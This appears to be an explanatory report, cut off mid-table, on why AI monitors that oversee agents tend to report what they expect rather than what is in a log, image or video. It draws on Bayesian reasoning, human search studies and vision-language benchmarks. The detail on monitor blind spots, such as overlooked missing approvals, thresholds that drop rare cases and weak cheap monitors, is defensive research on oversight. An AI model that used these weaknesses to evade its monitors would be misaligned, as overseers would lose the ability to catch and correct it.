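# When AI monitors report what they expect rather than what is there

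## What a monitor does, and how expectation enters its report

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, a mail account or a command line, to carry out a task step by step. A single run can take hundreds of steps, and a company can have thousands of runs going at once. People cannot read all of that, so developers have other AI models read much of it. These models sometimes report what is typical instead of what is in their input. For example, given a photograph of a dog altered to have five legs, a model may report four. Miscounting a dog's legs is harmless, but the same habit is more serious in a model whose job is to notice unusual events.

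A monitor is an AI model that reads another agent's actions or outputs and flags what looks wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one the company built for an internal model that works on its own for long periods. The monitor reads the agent's trajectory, the full record of a run, which includes the agent's actions, what it saw and often its stated reasoning. If the agent seems to be getting around a limit, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

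A judge is an AI model that grades an output or decides whether a task was done. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines the practice as using a language model to evaluate objects, actions or decisions against predefined rules, criteria or preferences. In one of the prompts it reproduces, the judge is given an article and a sentence and must answer yes or no to whether the article supports the sentence.

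An auditor is an AI model that investigates another model's behaviour or internals and reports what it finds. Suppose a developer suspects that training gave a model a hidden habit of praising one company's products. An auditor might question the model on a few hundred topics, or examine the numbers the model's network computes while it answers, and then report whether the habit is there.

The events that all these models exist to catch are rare. A developer who sees an agent misbehave in every third run fixes it before anyone relies on it, so the remaining misbehavior is mostly too infrequent for the developer to have seen. Attacks from outside are probably rare too. In a successful hijack, an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has planted in something it reads. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, expect such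 hijacks to make up a small and unknown share of sessions.

The true rate of bad behaviour by models is unknown. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors that try to predict misconduct, computes precision as if 8% of cases were bad. That figure is the rate of malicious requests from users, which the paper acknowledges is only the closest proxy available for the rate of bad behaviour by models. OpenAI observed no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access to its long-running model, but that record is consistent with either a well-behaved agent or a monitor that misses things.

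### Prior and evidence

A prior is what a model expects before it takes the present input into account. Bayes' rule, the standard rule of probability for revising a belief, shows how a prior and new evidence should combine. It is simplest in odds, where a probability of one in five becomes odds of 1 to 4:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the evidence is if the suspicion is true than if it is false.

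In this invented example, an agent deletes files, and each deletion should have an approval on record. One deletion in 10,000 is unauthorised. This is the base rate, meaning how often something occurs among all the cases a monitor sees. The monitor then reads a log entry with a blank approval field, which is 1,000 times more likely if the deletion was unauthorised than if it was authorised. The odds that the deletion was unauthorised rise from 1:9,999 to 1,000:9,999, a probability of about 9%. Counting cases gives the same answer. If every unauthorised deletion leaves the field blank, and a logging fault blanks it in one authorised deletion out of 1,000, then 10,000 deletions produce one blank field from an unauthorised deletion and about ten from authorised ones.

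So a monitor is right to use the base rate and conclude "probably authorised". If it started from even odds instead, it would put the probability of "unauthorised" at 99.9% and be wrong about ten times in eleven.

If the monitor underweights the evidence and treats the factor of 1,000 as about 32 (its square root, which is half the proper weight on a logarithmic scale), the probability falls to about 0.3%. If the operators have told the monitor to flag anything above 1%, it will raise a flag with the correct calculation but not with the faulty one. Both calculations use the same base rate and end in "probably authorised", so the conclusion alone does not reveal the error.

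Readers can't tell from the reported probability which kind of error the monitor made, either. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) writes a model's final log-odds as the prior log-odds multiplied by (1 + *a*), plus a term for the evidence. Under Bayes' rule *a* is zero; a positive *a* means that the prior counts for more than it should. In base-10 log-odds, the example starts at −4 and the evidence adds 3, which gives −1. If the monitor gives the evidence only half its proper weight, the result is −2.5. If it gives the evidence full weight but *a* is 0.375, the result is again −5.5 + 3 = −2.5. A monitor that underweights the evidence and one that overweights the prior can therefore both report 0.3%.

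Real language models have shown errors of this sort. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared how far models' probabilities moved on new evidence with how far they should move under Bayes' rule. All the models moved too little, though larger ones were more consistent with the rule. These were pre-trained models from 2025 or earlier, so the result is better evidence for the direction of the error than for its present size.

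In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) ran a related test, asking six models that take both images and text to estimate the position of a marker on a ruled line. A picture showed the marker with varying amounts of blur, a sentence gave its position as an interval of varying width, and the two disagreed slightly. An ideal observer gives more weight to the more precise source. All six models shifted their weighting in the right direction, but by only 11% to 82% of the ideal amount. The information that conflicted with the picture came from a sentence, not from the model's prior expectations, so this error is related to reporting what is expected but is not the same.

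In that experiment, between 39% and 78% of the answers repeated the midpoint of the interval in the sentence. A model that seems to give the picture a third of the weight may therefore be ignoring it on most trials and reading it on the others. The difference matters for the blank approval field, because a monitor that always treats 1,000 as 32 misses every such case, while one that overlooks the field half the time and otherwise weighs it properly catches half of them, and might catch more on a second pass.

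A monitor can calculate the probability correctly and still leave its reader badly informed. If it reports only "probably authorised", the reviewer cannot tell whether the log had a blank approval field or nothing odd in it. The reviewer may also know things that the monitor does not, such as that someone changed the agent's instructions last night and unauthorised deletions are now more like one in 100. With that prior and the same factor of 1,000, the probability that the deletion was unauthorised is 91%. Alternatively, a second log may contain an independent oddity about the same deletion, also worth a factor of 1,000. With the original prior, each log alone gives 9%, and the two together give 99%. The reviewer cannot work this out if each log's monitor reports only "probably authorised", and mentioning the blank field would take just one line.

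### Sensitivity and threshold

A threshold, such as the 1% line above, is how much evidence a monitor requires before it flags something. Sensitivity is how well a monitor can tell abnormal from normal, whatever its threshold. Recall is the share of real anomalies that a monitor flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

The table gives invented figures for 10,000 runs, of which 100 are bad. Each monitor gives every run a suspicion score, and the scores of normal and bad runs form two overlapping bell curves. The peaks are two standard deviations apart for monitor A and three for monitor B. Psychologists call that distance *d′* and use it to measure sensitivity.

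| Monitor | Bad runs flagged (of 100) | Normal runs flagged (of 9,900) | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, low threshold | 84 | 1,571 | 84% | 5% |
| A, high threshold | 37 | 99 | 37% | 27% |
| B, high threshold | 75 | 99 | 75% | 43% |

Raising A's threshold increases its precision but lowers its recall, and A gets no better at distinguishing bad runs from good ones. B finds twice as many bad runs with the same 99 false alarms.

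Precision also depends on the base rate, which is a property of the agents, not the monitor. This dependence is often hard to see in published tests. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues examined, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases, and none of the evaluations varied the share. Abbasi and colleagues then tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta that uses a language model to judge, from the user's request and the agent's actions, whether the latest action serves a goal the user did not set. On AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic agent sessions, AlignmentCheck running on the open model Llama 3.3 70B flagged 84.7% of the attacked sessions and 22.1% of the others.

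Dividing the first figure by the second gives a flag from this monitor a likelihood ratio of 3.8. The monitor's precision is then 79% in a test set that is half attacks, but only 7% at an attack rate of 2%. At the deletion example's rate of one in 10,000, the monitor would raise about 2,600 false alarms for every true one.

The ratio depends on the material being monitored. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 in place of Llama, it was about 23 on AgentDojo, a benchmark with recorded agent runs, and less than 3 on AgentDrift, where some of the harmless sessions are deliberately hard to tell from attacks. Operators who raise the threshold to avoid thousands of false alarms tend to lose the rare true case as well.

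### People who look for rare things

People raise their threshold for reporting a target when targets are rare, even if no one tells them to. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, trace this finding to the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, who had people search displays for a target. When the share of displays with a target fell from 50% to 1%, misses rose from 7% to 30%. Later studies found the effect with letters, road hazards, baggage X-rays and mammograms, and several found that the threshold shifted while sensitivity held steady. Kunar and colleagues lowered the threshold by falsely telling some untrained volunteers, who were searching mammograms for tumours, that they were missing about 40% of cancers when most people miss 20%. They then missed fewer cancers and raised more false alarms, with no significant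 change in sensitivity.

Expectation affects professionals too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases were positive, they missed 12%. The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways, so the rarity of cancer may not explain the whole difference, but all six readers found seven of the fifteen cancers that the clinic had missed. Evans and colleagues think reluctance to report something rare is usually sensible, since a person who believes he has seen a flying saucer probably has not, but is poorly suited to screening.

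How often people miss a target seems to depend on how rare that particular kind of target is. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, and 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

It is less clear how much of this carries over to an AI monitor, because psychologists disagree about the cause. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that many misses went away once people could take back a response. This points to hasty key presses, though that hardly explains the radiologists' misses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, interrupted 60 searchers at intervals to ask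 what they had been thinking about, and attributed most of the effect to daydreaming. A language model that reads each log in a fresh session hasn't just read a long run of dull logs, so its expectations come from its training and instructions. The human studies help explain how a threshold can shift without a change in sensitivity, but they are a poor guide to why a model's threshold would shift.

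In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) added displays with known targets to a search task and told people afterwards where the target had been. People then found more of the real targets, with hardly any false alarms, but the benefit depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones. Probe trials may therefore do little to prepare a searcher, human or AI, for an incident nobody has thought of.

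### Four causes of a miss

The monitor's report could fail to mention the blank approval field from the earlier example for four reasons, which call for different repairs.

The monitor may never have picked up what the approval field said, perhaps because the log was very long, or because the monitor was reading screenshots and lost the detail when it converted the image into numbers. To test this, an investigator can ask the monitor what the approval field at step 212 contains. If it can't answer even when given the step number, it didn't have the field's contents to reason from.

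A monitor may answer "approved" when the approval field in a log is blank. It may have failed to read the field, or it may have registered the blank but answered "approved" because approval fields nearly always contain that word. To tell which happened, a researcher needs a matched pair, which is two test items that differ in one detail, so that only that detail can change the answer. For example, two copies of the log could be identical except for a note at the top, with one note stating that the system fills in approvals automatically and the other that many approval fields are blank. If the monitor reads the field correctly only under the second note, it was able to read the field all along, and expectation caused the error.

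Both kinds of loss can occur in one model. Xie and Alanwar describe VoxParadox, a test for models that process speech. In the test, the voice contradicts the words, as when a young speaker claims to be elderly. Twelve models gave the answer that matched the sound in 6% to 31% of cases and the answer that matched the words in 64%. Some of the information about the voice faded inside the audio encoder, but some got through, and researchers could read it from the model's internal activity even though the model's answer still followed the words. Here a transcript overruled the sound, rather than a prior, but the distinction between lost and overruled information is the same.

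A monitor can also detect the blank field and count it as evidence, but not report it because the total is below its threshold, for example 0.3% against a threshold of 1%. A researcher can test for this by lowering the threshold to 0.1%, or by asking for a score instead of a yes or no, and checking whether the log now stands out from a normal one. *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar effect in people, from experiments like the one in which viewers of a filmed ball game fail to notice a gorilla. People who said they had seen nothing unusual still did better than chance when asked whether the unexpected object had been on the left or the right, or whether it was red or blue. Part of the miss was therefore caution about reporting, and Nartker and colleagues add that inattention had probably weakened perception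 as well.

The remaining possibility is that the monitor noticed the field but left it out because nobody asked about it. Its instructions were to check whether the agent had freed up disk space, and it reported only that the agent had. If so, the monitor should mention the field when told to report anything unusual, whether or not it bears on the question.

These tests interfere with what they measure. Asking about the approval field suggests that something is wrong with it, and asking for anything unusual makes unusual things seem likelier, so either question can shift the monitor's prior as well as reveal what it had already registered. Asking the same question about a normal log controls for this. If the monitor reports a blank field there too, it is responding to the suggestion, and its correct answer about the bad log is not evidence that it had registered the blank field.

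## Altered photographs and logos: models count what is usually there

A monitor that reads screenshots or watches video is a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text and answers in text. To test whether such a model reports what is in a picture or what is usually in similar pictures, researchers use counterfactual images, which show a familiar thing with one feature changed, such as a dog with five legs. A model that is just bad at counting should answer "six" about as often as "four". If it nearly always answers "four", it is probably relying on what it learned about dogs in training.

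### Seven kinds of altered image

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested five models this way: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Their benchmark, VLMBias, has 1,392 images of seven kinds. They made the animals and logos with image generators, and people rejected any picture that was poor or debatable. They drew the other kinds of image with code.

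Earlier tests often put the expected answer in the question, for example by asking "Is the mouse smaller than the cat?" about a picture in which the cat is smaller. That makes it hard to tell whether the wording or the picture misled the model. Vo and colleagues asked neutral questions, each worded in two ways, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" and "Count the legs of this animal."

They also checked that the models knew the subjects. All five models answered every question correctly on 66 unaltered images, which covered every kind of image except the patterned grids, but mostly failed on the counterfactual images.

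| Kind of image | Example of a change | Correct answers | Bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | A fifth leg on a dog | 2.12% | 94.14% |
| Logos | A fourth stripe on an Adidas shoe | 6.13% | 92.99% |
| Flags | One star too many | 9.25% | 88.92% |
| Chess pieces | One piece missing from the starting position | 26.25% | 67.92% |
| Game boards | A Sudoku grid with eight rows | 2.26% | 93.45% |
| Optical illusions | Two circles that really do differ in size | 50.87% | 49.05% |
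| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22.44% | 43.45% |
| Mean | | 17.05% | 75.70% |

The bias rate is the share of answers that match what would be true of the unaltered image. The averages in the last row understate the problem, because half of the illusion images are unaltered originals and every illusion question has a yes-or-no answer, so a model that guesses gets half right. On the other six kinds of image, the models were right about 11% of the time and gave the expected answer about 80% of the time. The illusions show the same tendency when the originals and altered versions are scored separately. GPT-4.1, for example, was right on 92% of the originals and 5% of the altered versions.

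Vo and colleagues then asked whether the picture showed the usual thing, for example "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" All five models were right on every unaltered image, but on average they were right on only 25.11% of the altered ones. Even with the original and the altered animal side by side, they answered that the number of legs differed in only 11.76% of cases. These two results are weaker evidence than the counts because vision-language models tend to answer "yes" whatever the picture shows, as Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) note in *CounterCount*, a later test of the same bias, and here the right answer for every altered image was "no".

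Asking a model the same question again rarely corrects its answer. When Vo and colleagues ran o4-mini and Sonnet 3.7 five times on every question, each model gave its most frequent answer about 93% of the time. Average accuracy was 17.89%, and only 26.55% of questions got at least one right answer in five tries. The models reported 91% confidence on average. A monitor with this fault would therefore probably repeat its mistake on a second pass, and a reviewer could not use its stated confidence to decide which reports to check.

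People make the same mistake if they get only a glimpse. Vo and colleagues showed the animal pictures to 78 volunteers for between 0.2 and 2 seconds. At 0.2 seconds, the volunteers correctly counted the legs of half the altered animals and gave the usual number for 34%. At 2 seconds they were right 94% of the time, so the extra legs are easy to see.

### When the input itself creates the expectation

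A five-legged dog conflicts with what a model learned in training. Most logs are less familiar than a dog, and a monitor's expectations about them come partly from the log itself, since after 200 routine steps the next one will probably be routine too. The patterned grids in VLMBias come closest to this situation, because Vo and colleagues invented the patterns for the test and no model could have memorised them.

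Each grid has 6 to 12 cells on a side. The cells contain dots, as on dice, or tally marks, and the number in a cell rises from one at the edge of the grid to a maximum in the middle. Vo and colleagues broke this pattern in a single cell away from the edge by removing a dot or tally mark, adding a tally mark, or replacing a dot with a square, triangle or star. They then gave models the cell's position, such as C3, and asked how many circles or lines it contained.

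The models answered correctly 22.44% of the time. Sonnet 3.7 did best, with 35% correct. The number that the pattern predicts made up 43.45% of all answers and 56% of the wrong ones. For the animals, the expected number made up 96% of the wrong answers, so either a new pattern influences the models less than a familiar fact about dogs does, or the grids are harder to read for other reasons.

A third of the grid answers were neither right nor what the pattern predicts, which suggests that the models often misread the cell or looked at the wrong one. Looking at the wrong cell would also inflate the bias rate, because usually at least two of the four neighbouring cells contain the number that the pattern predicts for the altered cell. Vo and colleagues left the grids out of their check on unaltered images, so there is no figure for how often the models can read an ordinary cell. The 43% is therefore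 best taken as an upper limit on the share of answers that the pattern caused. Testing the models on the same cell with the same dots, once in a regular grid and once among cells with random numbers, would settle how large that share is.

Cropping and enlarging the images did not solve the problem either. When o4-mini had tools for this, it used them on 47% of the grid questions and got only 19% of those right. On chess positions, its accuracy with the tools was 75%.

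Asking a monitor what the approval field at step 212 contains is much like asking a model about cell C3. The monitor's task is easier in one way, because it can find step 212 in a text log without locating a small square in a picture. But a monitor in actual use has a harder task overall, because nobody tells it which step to look at.

### A cleaner test: CounterCount

VLMBias is an imperfect test of expectation because its flags and boards can have well over a dozen stars or lines, and models miscount that many even when they have no expectation. It also covers few subjects. Another benchmark, Chen, Hu and colleagues' *CDH-Bench* (2026), has 300 pairs of ordinary and anomalous images. But counting is only one of its three kinds of anomaly, and Alzahrani and colleagues found some of the images ambiguous.

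Alzahrani and colleagues built CounterCount to avoid these problems. It has 554 matched pairs of pictures, covering 379 subjects from geckos to the Starbucks logo, and most of the counts are small. For each pair, an image generator made an ordinary picture and then changed the number of one part, keeping the viewpoint, lighting and background the same. People checked every pair. The models chose from four numbers, which always included the usual number and the true one.

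The 16 models in the revised version of the study include two closed models from mid-2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the ordinary images to 49.5% on the counterfactual ones. Sonnet 5 scored highest on the ordinary images, at 96.9%, but only 47.5% on the counterfactual ones. The open model Gemma 4 31B did better on the counterfactual images, at 64.6%. A high score on ordinary images is therefore weak evidence that a model is using the image, since it can get the same score from memory.

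Models gave the usual number in 39.1% of their answers to counterfactual images and another wrong number in 11.4%, so 77% of their errors were the usual number. Random errors would have matched it only a third of the time, because each question offered three wrong options. When the models had to supply the number themselves, accuracy still fell by a similar amount, from 90.9% to 46.8%, so the multiple-choice format did not create the effect.

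Alzahrani and colleagues switched reasoning off in these main runs and limited answers to 128 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The results therefore show how models answer without reasoning first. They fairly represent a cheap monitor that must read millions of steps, but not one that can reason before answering.

Models overlooked missing parts far more often than extra ones. The bias rate was 64% to 67% when a picture lacked a part, such as one of an animal's four legs, and 22% to 36% when it had extra parts. This may be because a missing leg leaves only a gap, which the model can fill from memory, whereas an extra tail is visible in the picture. If this carries over to logs, monitors should be worse at noticing a skipped test or a missing approval than an unexpected command. Images alone can't establish that, but it would be easy to test with matched pairs of logs.

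The effect also varied with the subject. Models gave the usual number for 73% of altered insects and other crawling creatures, but for only 9% of altered houses. This makes sense if expectation is the cause, since spiders have eight legs, while the number of chimneys on a cottage varies.

People scored 98.9% on the ordinary images and 97.5% on the counterfactual ones. The comparison with models somewhat favors people, because each human score is a majority vote of 25 annotators. The annotators had also passed a qualifying trial in which six of the ten pictures were altered, so they had learned to expect odd pictures, while the models had no such preview. These advantages probably don't explain much of the gap, since volunteers in the earlier study, who answered individually after a two-second look, scored only slightly lower.

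The two studies found different effects of model size. Vo and colleagues found that larger open models gave the usual answer more often, with a bias rate of 53% for a Qwen2.5-VL model with 7 billion parameters and 68% for one with 72 billion. In CounterCount, larger models generally did better than smaller ones in the same family, except in the Gemma 3 family. Changes in training may explain the difference, since the families in CounterCount are mostly newer, but the many large counts in VLMBias make the comparison uncertain.

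### Where the evidence goes missing

A vision-language model first passes the picture through an encoder, which turns each small patch into a list of numbers called an image token. A language model then processes these tokens together with the question. Information about the fifth leg could be lost in the encoder, or it could reach the language model and have no effect on the answer.

To find out, Vo and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that work on a model's internal numbers. If a probe can separate four-legged animals from five-legged ones, the information is still present at that point in the model. They used LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model whose language model has half a billion parameters. A probe on the encoder's output was right 95.26% of the time, and a probe on the language model's last layer was right 89.08% of the time. The model's own answers were right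 49.71% of the time, no better than guessing, because it answered "four" for nearly every five-legged animal.

So the loss seems to happen at the very end. But the five-legged animals had gone through an extra round of editing, so the probes may have detected traces of the editing along with the leg. Vo and colleagues ran the same test with plain drawings of four or five rectangles, which involve neither that editing nor knowledge about animals. The probe on the encoder's output was right 99.42% of the time and the model 65.52%. The model therefore used the evidence somewhat better when there was no usual number to expect, but still not well.

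Other work has found the same gap outside counting. In *Hidden in plain sight* (2025), Fu, Bonnen and colleagues compared vision-language models with direct readouts of the models' own visual encoders on tasks such as judging depth. The full models did far worse, mainly because the language model made poor use of visual information it had. In *Pixels versus priors* (2025), Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues showed models pictures of things in the wrong colour or size, such as a blue strawberry, and tracked which answer was ahead at each layer. The remembered answer led in the early layers, but the answer matching the picture tended to overtake it in the middle and later ones. Models therefore don't always report what they expect, and colour may be easier to read from a picture than a count is.

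However, a model can fail to use visual evidence even when it has no expectation about the answer. *ResVision* (2026) describes an experiment with strips of 6 to 20 small objects, for which there is no usual number. A linear probe recovered every count from the image tokens of the model Qwen 3.8-Flash-Next, so the encoder had preserved the counts. Yet the model answered correctly at least 93% of the time with six or eight objects, 27% of the time with ten, and never with twelve or more. The good results with few objects support CounterCount's approach, because they suggest that a recent model can count small numbers of objects.

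*Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) offers another argument for suppressed evidence. It reports that when three models answered CDH-Bench questions eight times instead of once, the chance of at least one right answer rose by 15 to 22 percentage points, and concludes that the models had perceived the anomaly all along. But CDH-Bench uses yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, and a model guessing at random on a yes-or-no question would be right at least once in eight tries 99.6% of the time. The gain is therefore weak evidence that the models had seen the anomaly.

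### Attention to the parts that count

A model's attention mechanism sets how much each token, including each image token, contributes to its next word. Alzahrani and colleagues measured how much attention went to the parts the model had to count. In Qwen3-VL-8B, these parts got about 35% more attention when the answer was right than when it was wrong. In Gemma 3 4B, they got about 20% more.

This is only a correlation, so they also tried changing the attention while the model was answering. Inside the model, every token has an attention score *z*, and a higher score means that the token contributes more. They adjusted the scores as follows:

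*z* (new) = *z* + log *α*, for image tokens on the counted parts

*z* (new) = *z* + log *β*, for all other image tokens

The model turns scores into weights by exponentiating them and dividing by the total, so adding log *α* multiplies a token's weight by *α* before the division. With *α* = 3, parts that had 5% of the attention would get about 14%. The term log *β* lowers the weight of the rest of the picture, unless *β* is 1, in which case its logarithm is zero and nothing changes. If *β* is 0, the logarithm is minus infinity and those tokens get no weight. Each attention head computes its own set of weights, and Alzahrani and colleagues applied the change only to the 5% to 10% of heads that already focused most on the counted parts.

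Across 14 open models, this raised accuracy on counterfactual images by 3.3 points and lowered the bias rate by 4.0. Alzahrani and colleagues tried twelve settings and kept the best for each model, so they treat the gain as an upper limit. The gain is small next to the 42-point gap between ordinary and counterfactual images, so misdirected attention, at least the kind this method can correct, explains only a small part of the failure. The gain does show that the models underused some of the available evidence, since the method adds no information except where to look.

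Models sometimes seem to miscount even when they attend to the right part of the image. Vo and colleagues describe an Audi logo altered to have five rings. Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended strongly to all five in its final layer but still answered "4".

*Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick, 2026) tested a different conflict and suggests one reason why recognising something in a picture has such a strong effect. It gave models a sentence that contradicted a well-known fact, for instance by placing a landmark in the wrong country, then asked about the landmark by name or with a photograph. Gemma 3 12B gave the fact from its training in 2% of cases when the question used the name, and in 83% when it used the photograph. The gap varied widely between models and kinds of fact, and the larger Gemma 3 27B showed almost none.

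Paraselli and colleagues traced the difference to timing. When the model reads a name, its early layers detect the contradicting sentence and dampen the parts of the network that retrieve stored facts. Recognising a landmark in a photograph takes more layers, and by then the network is already passing the stored fact towards the answer. The experiment tested the stored fact against a sentence, not a detail of the picture, so it can't directly explain the five-legged dog result. It does suggest that a monitor reading screenshots might recognise a familiar program and ignore a written note about a recent change to it.

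### What reduces the error

Alzahrani and colleagues tried three other remedies. All of them helped a little.

| Remedy | Models | Gain in accuracy (points) | Fall in bias rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurring everything except the counted parts | 16 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| Warning that some images are altered | 16 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| Switching reasoning on | 4 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Increasing attention to the counted parts | 14 | 3.3 | 4.0 |

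Blurring everything except the dog's legs tests whether the model falls back on memory because it recognises the subject. The legs still look like a dog's, so blurring can't prevent recognition altogether. Vo and colleagues went further and removed or replaced the background of their images. For the animals, they cropped the picture to show only the lower half with the legs. Accuracy rose from 17% to 38%, and the bias rate fell from 76% to 35%.

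These figures also show how many errors would remain without the influence of expectation. The share of answers that were wrong in some way other than the expected one rose from about 7% before the change to about 27% after it. Of the answers that no longer matched expectation, roughly half became correct and the rest became ordinary miscounts.

The warning said that some images were digitally altered and ended with "Count only what you actually see." It raised accuracy on counterfactual images to 53.8% and had little effect on ordinary ones, which suggests that it didn't simply make the models quicker to report oddities everywhere. Misunderstanding the question is probably not the main cause of the errors either. If the models erred mainly because they took a question about how many legs "this dog" has to be about dogs in general, such an explicit instruction should have helped far more.

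In VLMBias, instructions helped even less. Telling the models to rely only on the image raised accuracy by 1.87 points, and asking them to double-check raised it by 2.70. On the animal images, telling them to locate each leg and then count the legs one by one raised it by 0.67 points.

A stronger hint had a large effect, but mostly on which wrong answer the model gave. Vo and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 and o4-mini two labelled examples, one with four legs and one with five, and told them that the animal in question had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10% to 61%. The bias rate of o4-mini fell from 97% to 13%, but its accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8%, so it mostly stopped answering "four" but still usually miscounted. GPT-4.1's gain is hard to interpret, because the hint rules out the usual number and makes "five" an obvious guess. Similarly, a monitor told that something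 is wrong with a log might stop reporting that all is well but name the wrong problem.

### Longer reasoning and closer looking

Reasoning lets a model write out intermediate steps before it answers. In CounterCount, the gain from reasoning was 3.8 points across four models, each run once with up to 16,384 tokens for these steps. When the models had to supply the number themselves, the gain was 4.6 points. Paraselli and colleagues also found that step-by-step reasoning did little to close the gap between names and photographs.

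Vo and colleagues found that, on part of their benchmark, accuracy rose to about 40% as the number of reasoning tokens increased and then declined, while the bias rate kept falling. They interpret the decline as overthinking, in which the model considers more alternatives and drops the usual answer without finding the right one. It may also be that models reason longest about the pictures that are hardest for them, so accuracy on those questions would have been low anyway. The CounterCount comparison avoids this problem because it tests the same questions with and without reasoning, but it doesn't vary the length of the reasoning. The two results are compatible. Some reasoning helps modestly, and it is unclear whether a great deal of it does harm.

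o3 used no reasoning tokens on 36% of the questions, and o4-mini used its cropping and enlarging tools on only 30%. When o4-mini used the tools, its accuracy was 52%, compared with about 25% overall. Because the model determined when to use them, part of that difference may come from which questions it used them on. On the animal images, accuracy was only 8% even with the tools.

Cropping can also reduce accuracy. In a ResVision experiment, a model had to locate an enlarged detail within a scene. It was right 72% of the time when given the detail with the whole picture, and 40% to 58% of the time when given the detail alone.

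Models that must point to each item before counting did much better. Vo and colleagues tested three that can output the coordinates of every leg they find. Moondream, with only 2 billion parameters, was right on 74% of the altered animals, and Molmo 72B on 90% when it used pointing. A model that has marked five separate legs is unlikely to answer "four". For a monitor, the equivalent might be to copy out each approval field before judging the run, which would commit it to what the log contains. Pointing did not help with the patterned grids, where the three models scored between 0% and 14%.

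### How much of the failure is expectation?

Vision-language models count poorly even when they have no expectation about the answer. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reports on BabyVision, a benchmark of basic visual tasks. When asked how many blocks were in a 3D stack, the best model was right 20.5% of the time and people were always right. In CounterCount, accuracy on counterfactual images fell from 69% with two parts to count to 20% with seven or more. Miscounting could therefore explain much of the failure on flags and game boards in VLMBias, although the high bias rates there suggest that models answered from memory instead of attempting a hard count.

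CounterCount allows a rough estimate of how much expectation affects the answers. Each question offered the usual number, which was wrong, and two other wrong numbers. Models chose those two in 11.4% of answers, or about 5.7% each. If expectation played no part, they should have chosen the usual number about 5.7% of the time as well. They chose it 39.1% of the time, so the estimated effect of expectation is about 33 percentage points. This assumes that an unbiased model would choose all three wrong numbers equally often, which is not quite right, but no plausible correction would make the effect small.

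Synthetic images are another possible source of error, because image generators also tend to produce what is usually there. Vo and colleagues report that when they asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings in its logo, it often drew four. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that only 36.4% of its counterfactual counting images passed inspection, compared with 88.9% of those with a changed colour. The images that passed are an unusual selection, and some may contain an extra leg that is blurred or oddly attached. But people read the pictures in both benchmarks without trouble, and models also failed on the flags and boards drawn by code, so poor images can't account for much of the result. It is harder to say whether models would do better or worse on photographs of real anomalies. Alzahrani and colleagues used synthetic pictures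 because pairs of natural photographs that differ only in the number of one part are very hard to find.

Newer models have improved, but unevenly. In VLMBias, GPT-5 scored 30.72% on average. It got 85% of the altered chess positions right but only 5% of the altered animals. xAI's Grok 4 scored 17.71%, no better than the older models. In November 2026, *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* introduced ContraSense, a set of images that violate various common expectations. The best closed model scored about 60%, and people scored 96.04%.

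## Surveillance video: models that call almost everything normal

The questions about altered photographs specified which feature to count, but a model monitoring a security camera has to notice without such help that something is wrong. *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?* (Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small, cheap Google model from 2025.

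Yao and colleagues used test footage from two collections. ShanghaiTech comes from 13 fixed cameras on a university campus, and CHAD shows actors in a car park. The researchers cut the footage into clips of one, two or three seconds. The model had to label each clip 1 for abnormal or 0 for normal, without explanation. A clip counted as abnormal if any of its frames did.

Yao and colleagues wrote one prompt and had other language models write twelve more. One of the twelve defined abnormal behaviour as anything "out of the ordinary, unexpected, unsafe" or inconsistent with normal human activity, and added that everyday actions were normal. With this prompt, the model flagged 4.46% of the abnormal three-second clips from ShanghaiTech and none of the normal ones. When the prompt also listed the kinds of anomaly in ShanghaiTech, recall rose to 53.33% and precision fell to 81.16%.

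| Footage (three-second clips) | Prompt | Recall | Precision | Median recall, all 13 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShanghaiTech | General definition | 4.46% | 100% | 5.0% |
| ShanghaiTech | With list of anomalies | 53.33% | 81.16% | 35.7% |
| CHAD | General definition | 7.18% | 95.10% | 6.6% |
| CHAD | With list of anomalies | 11.38% | 89.34% | 14.5% |

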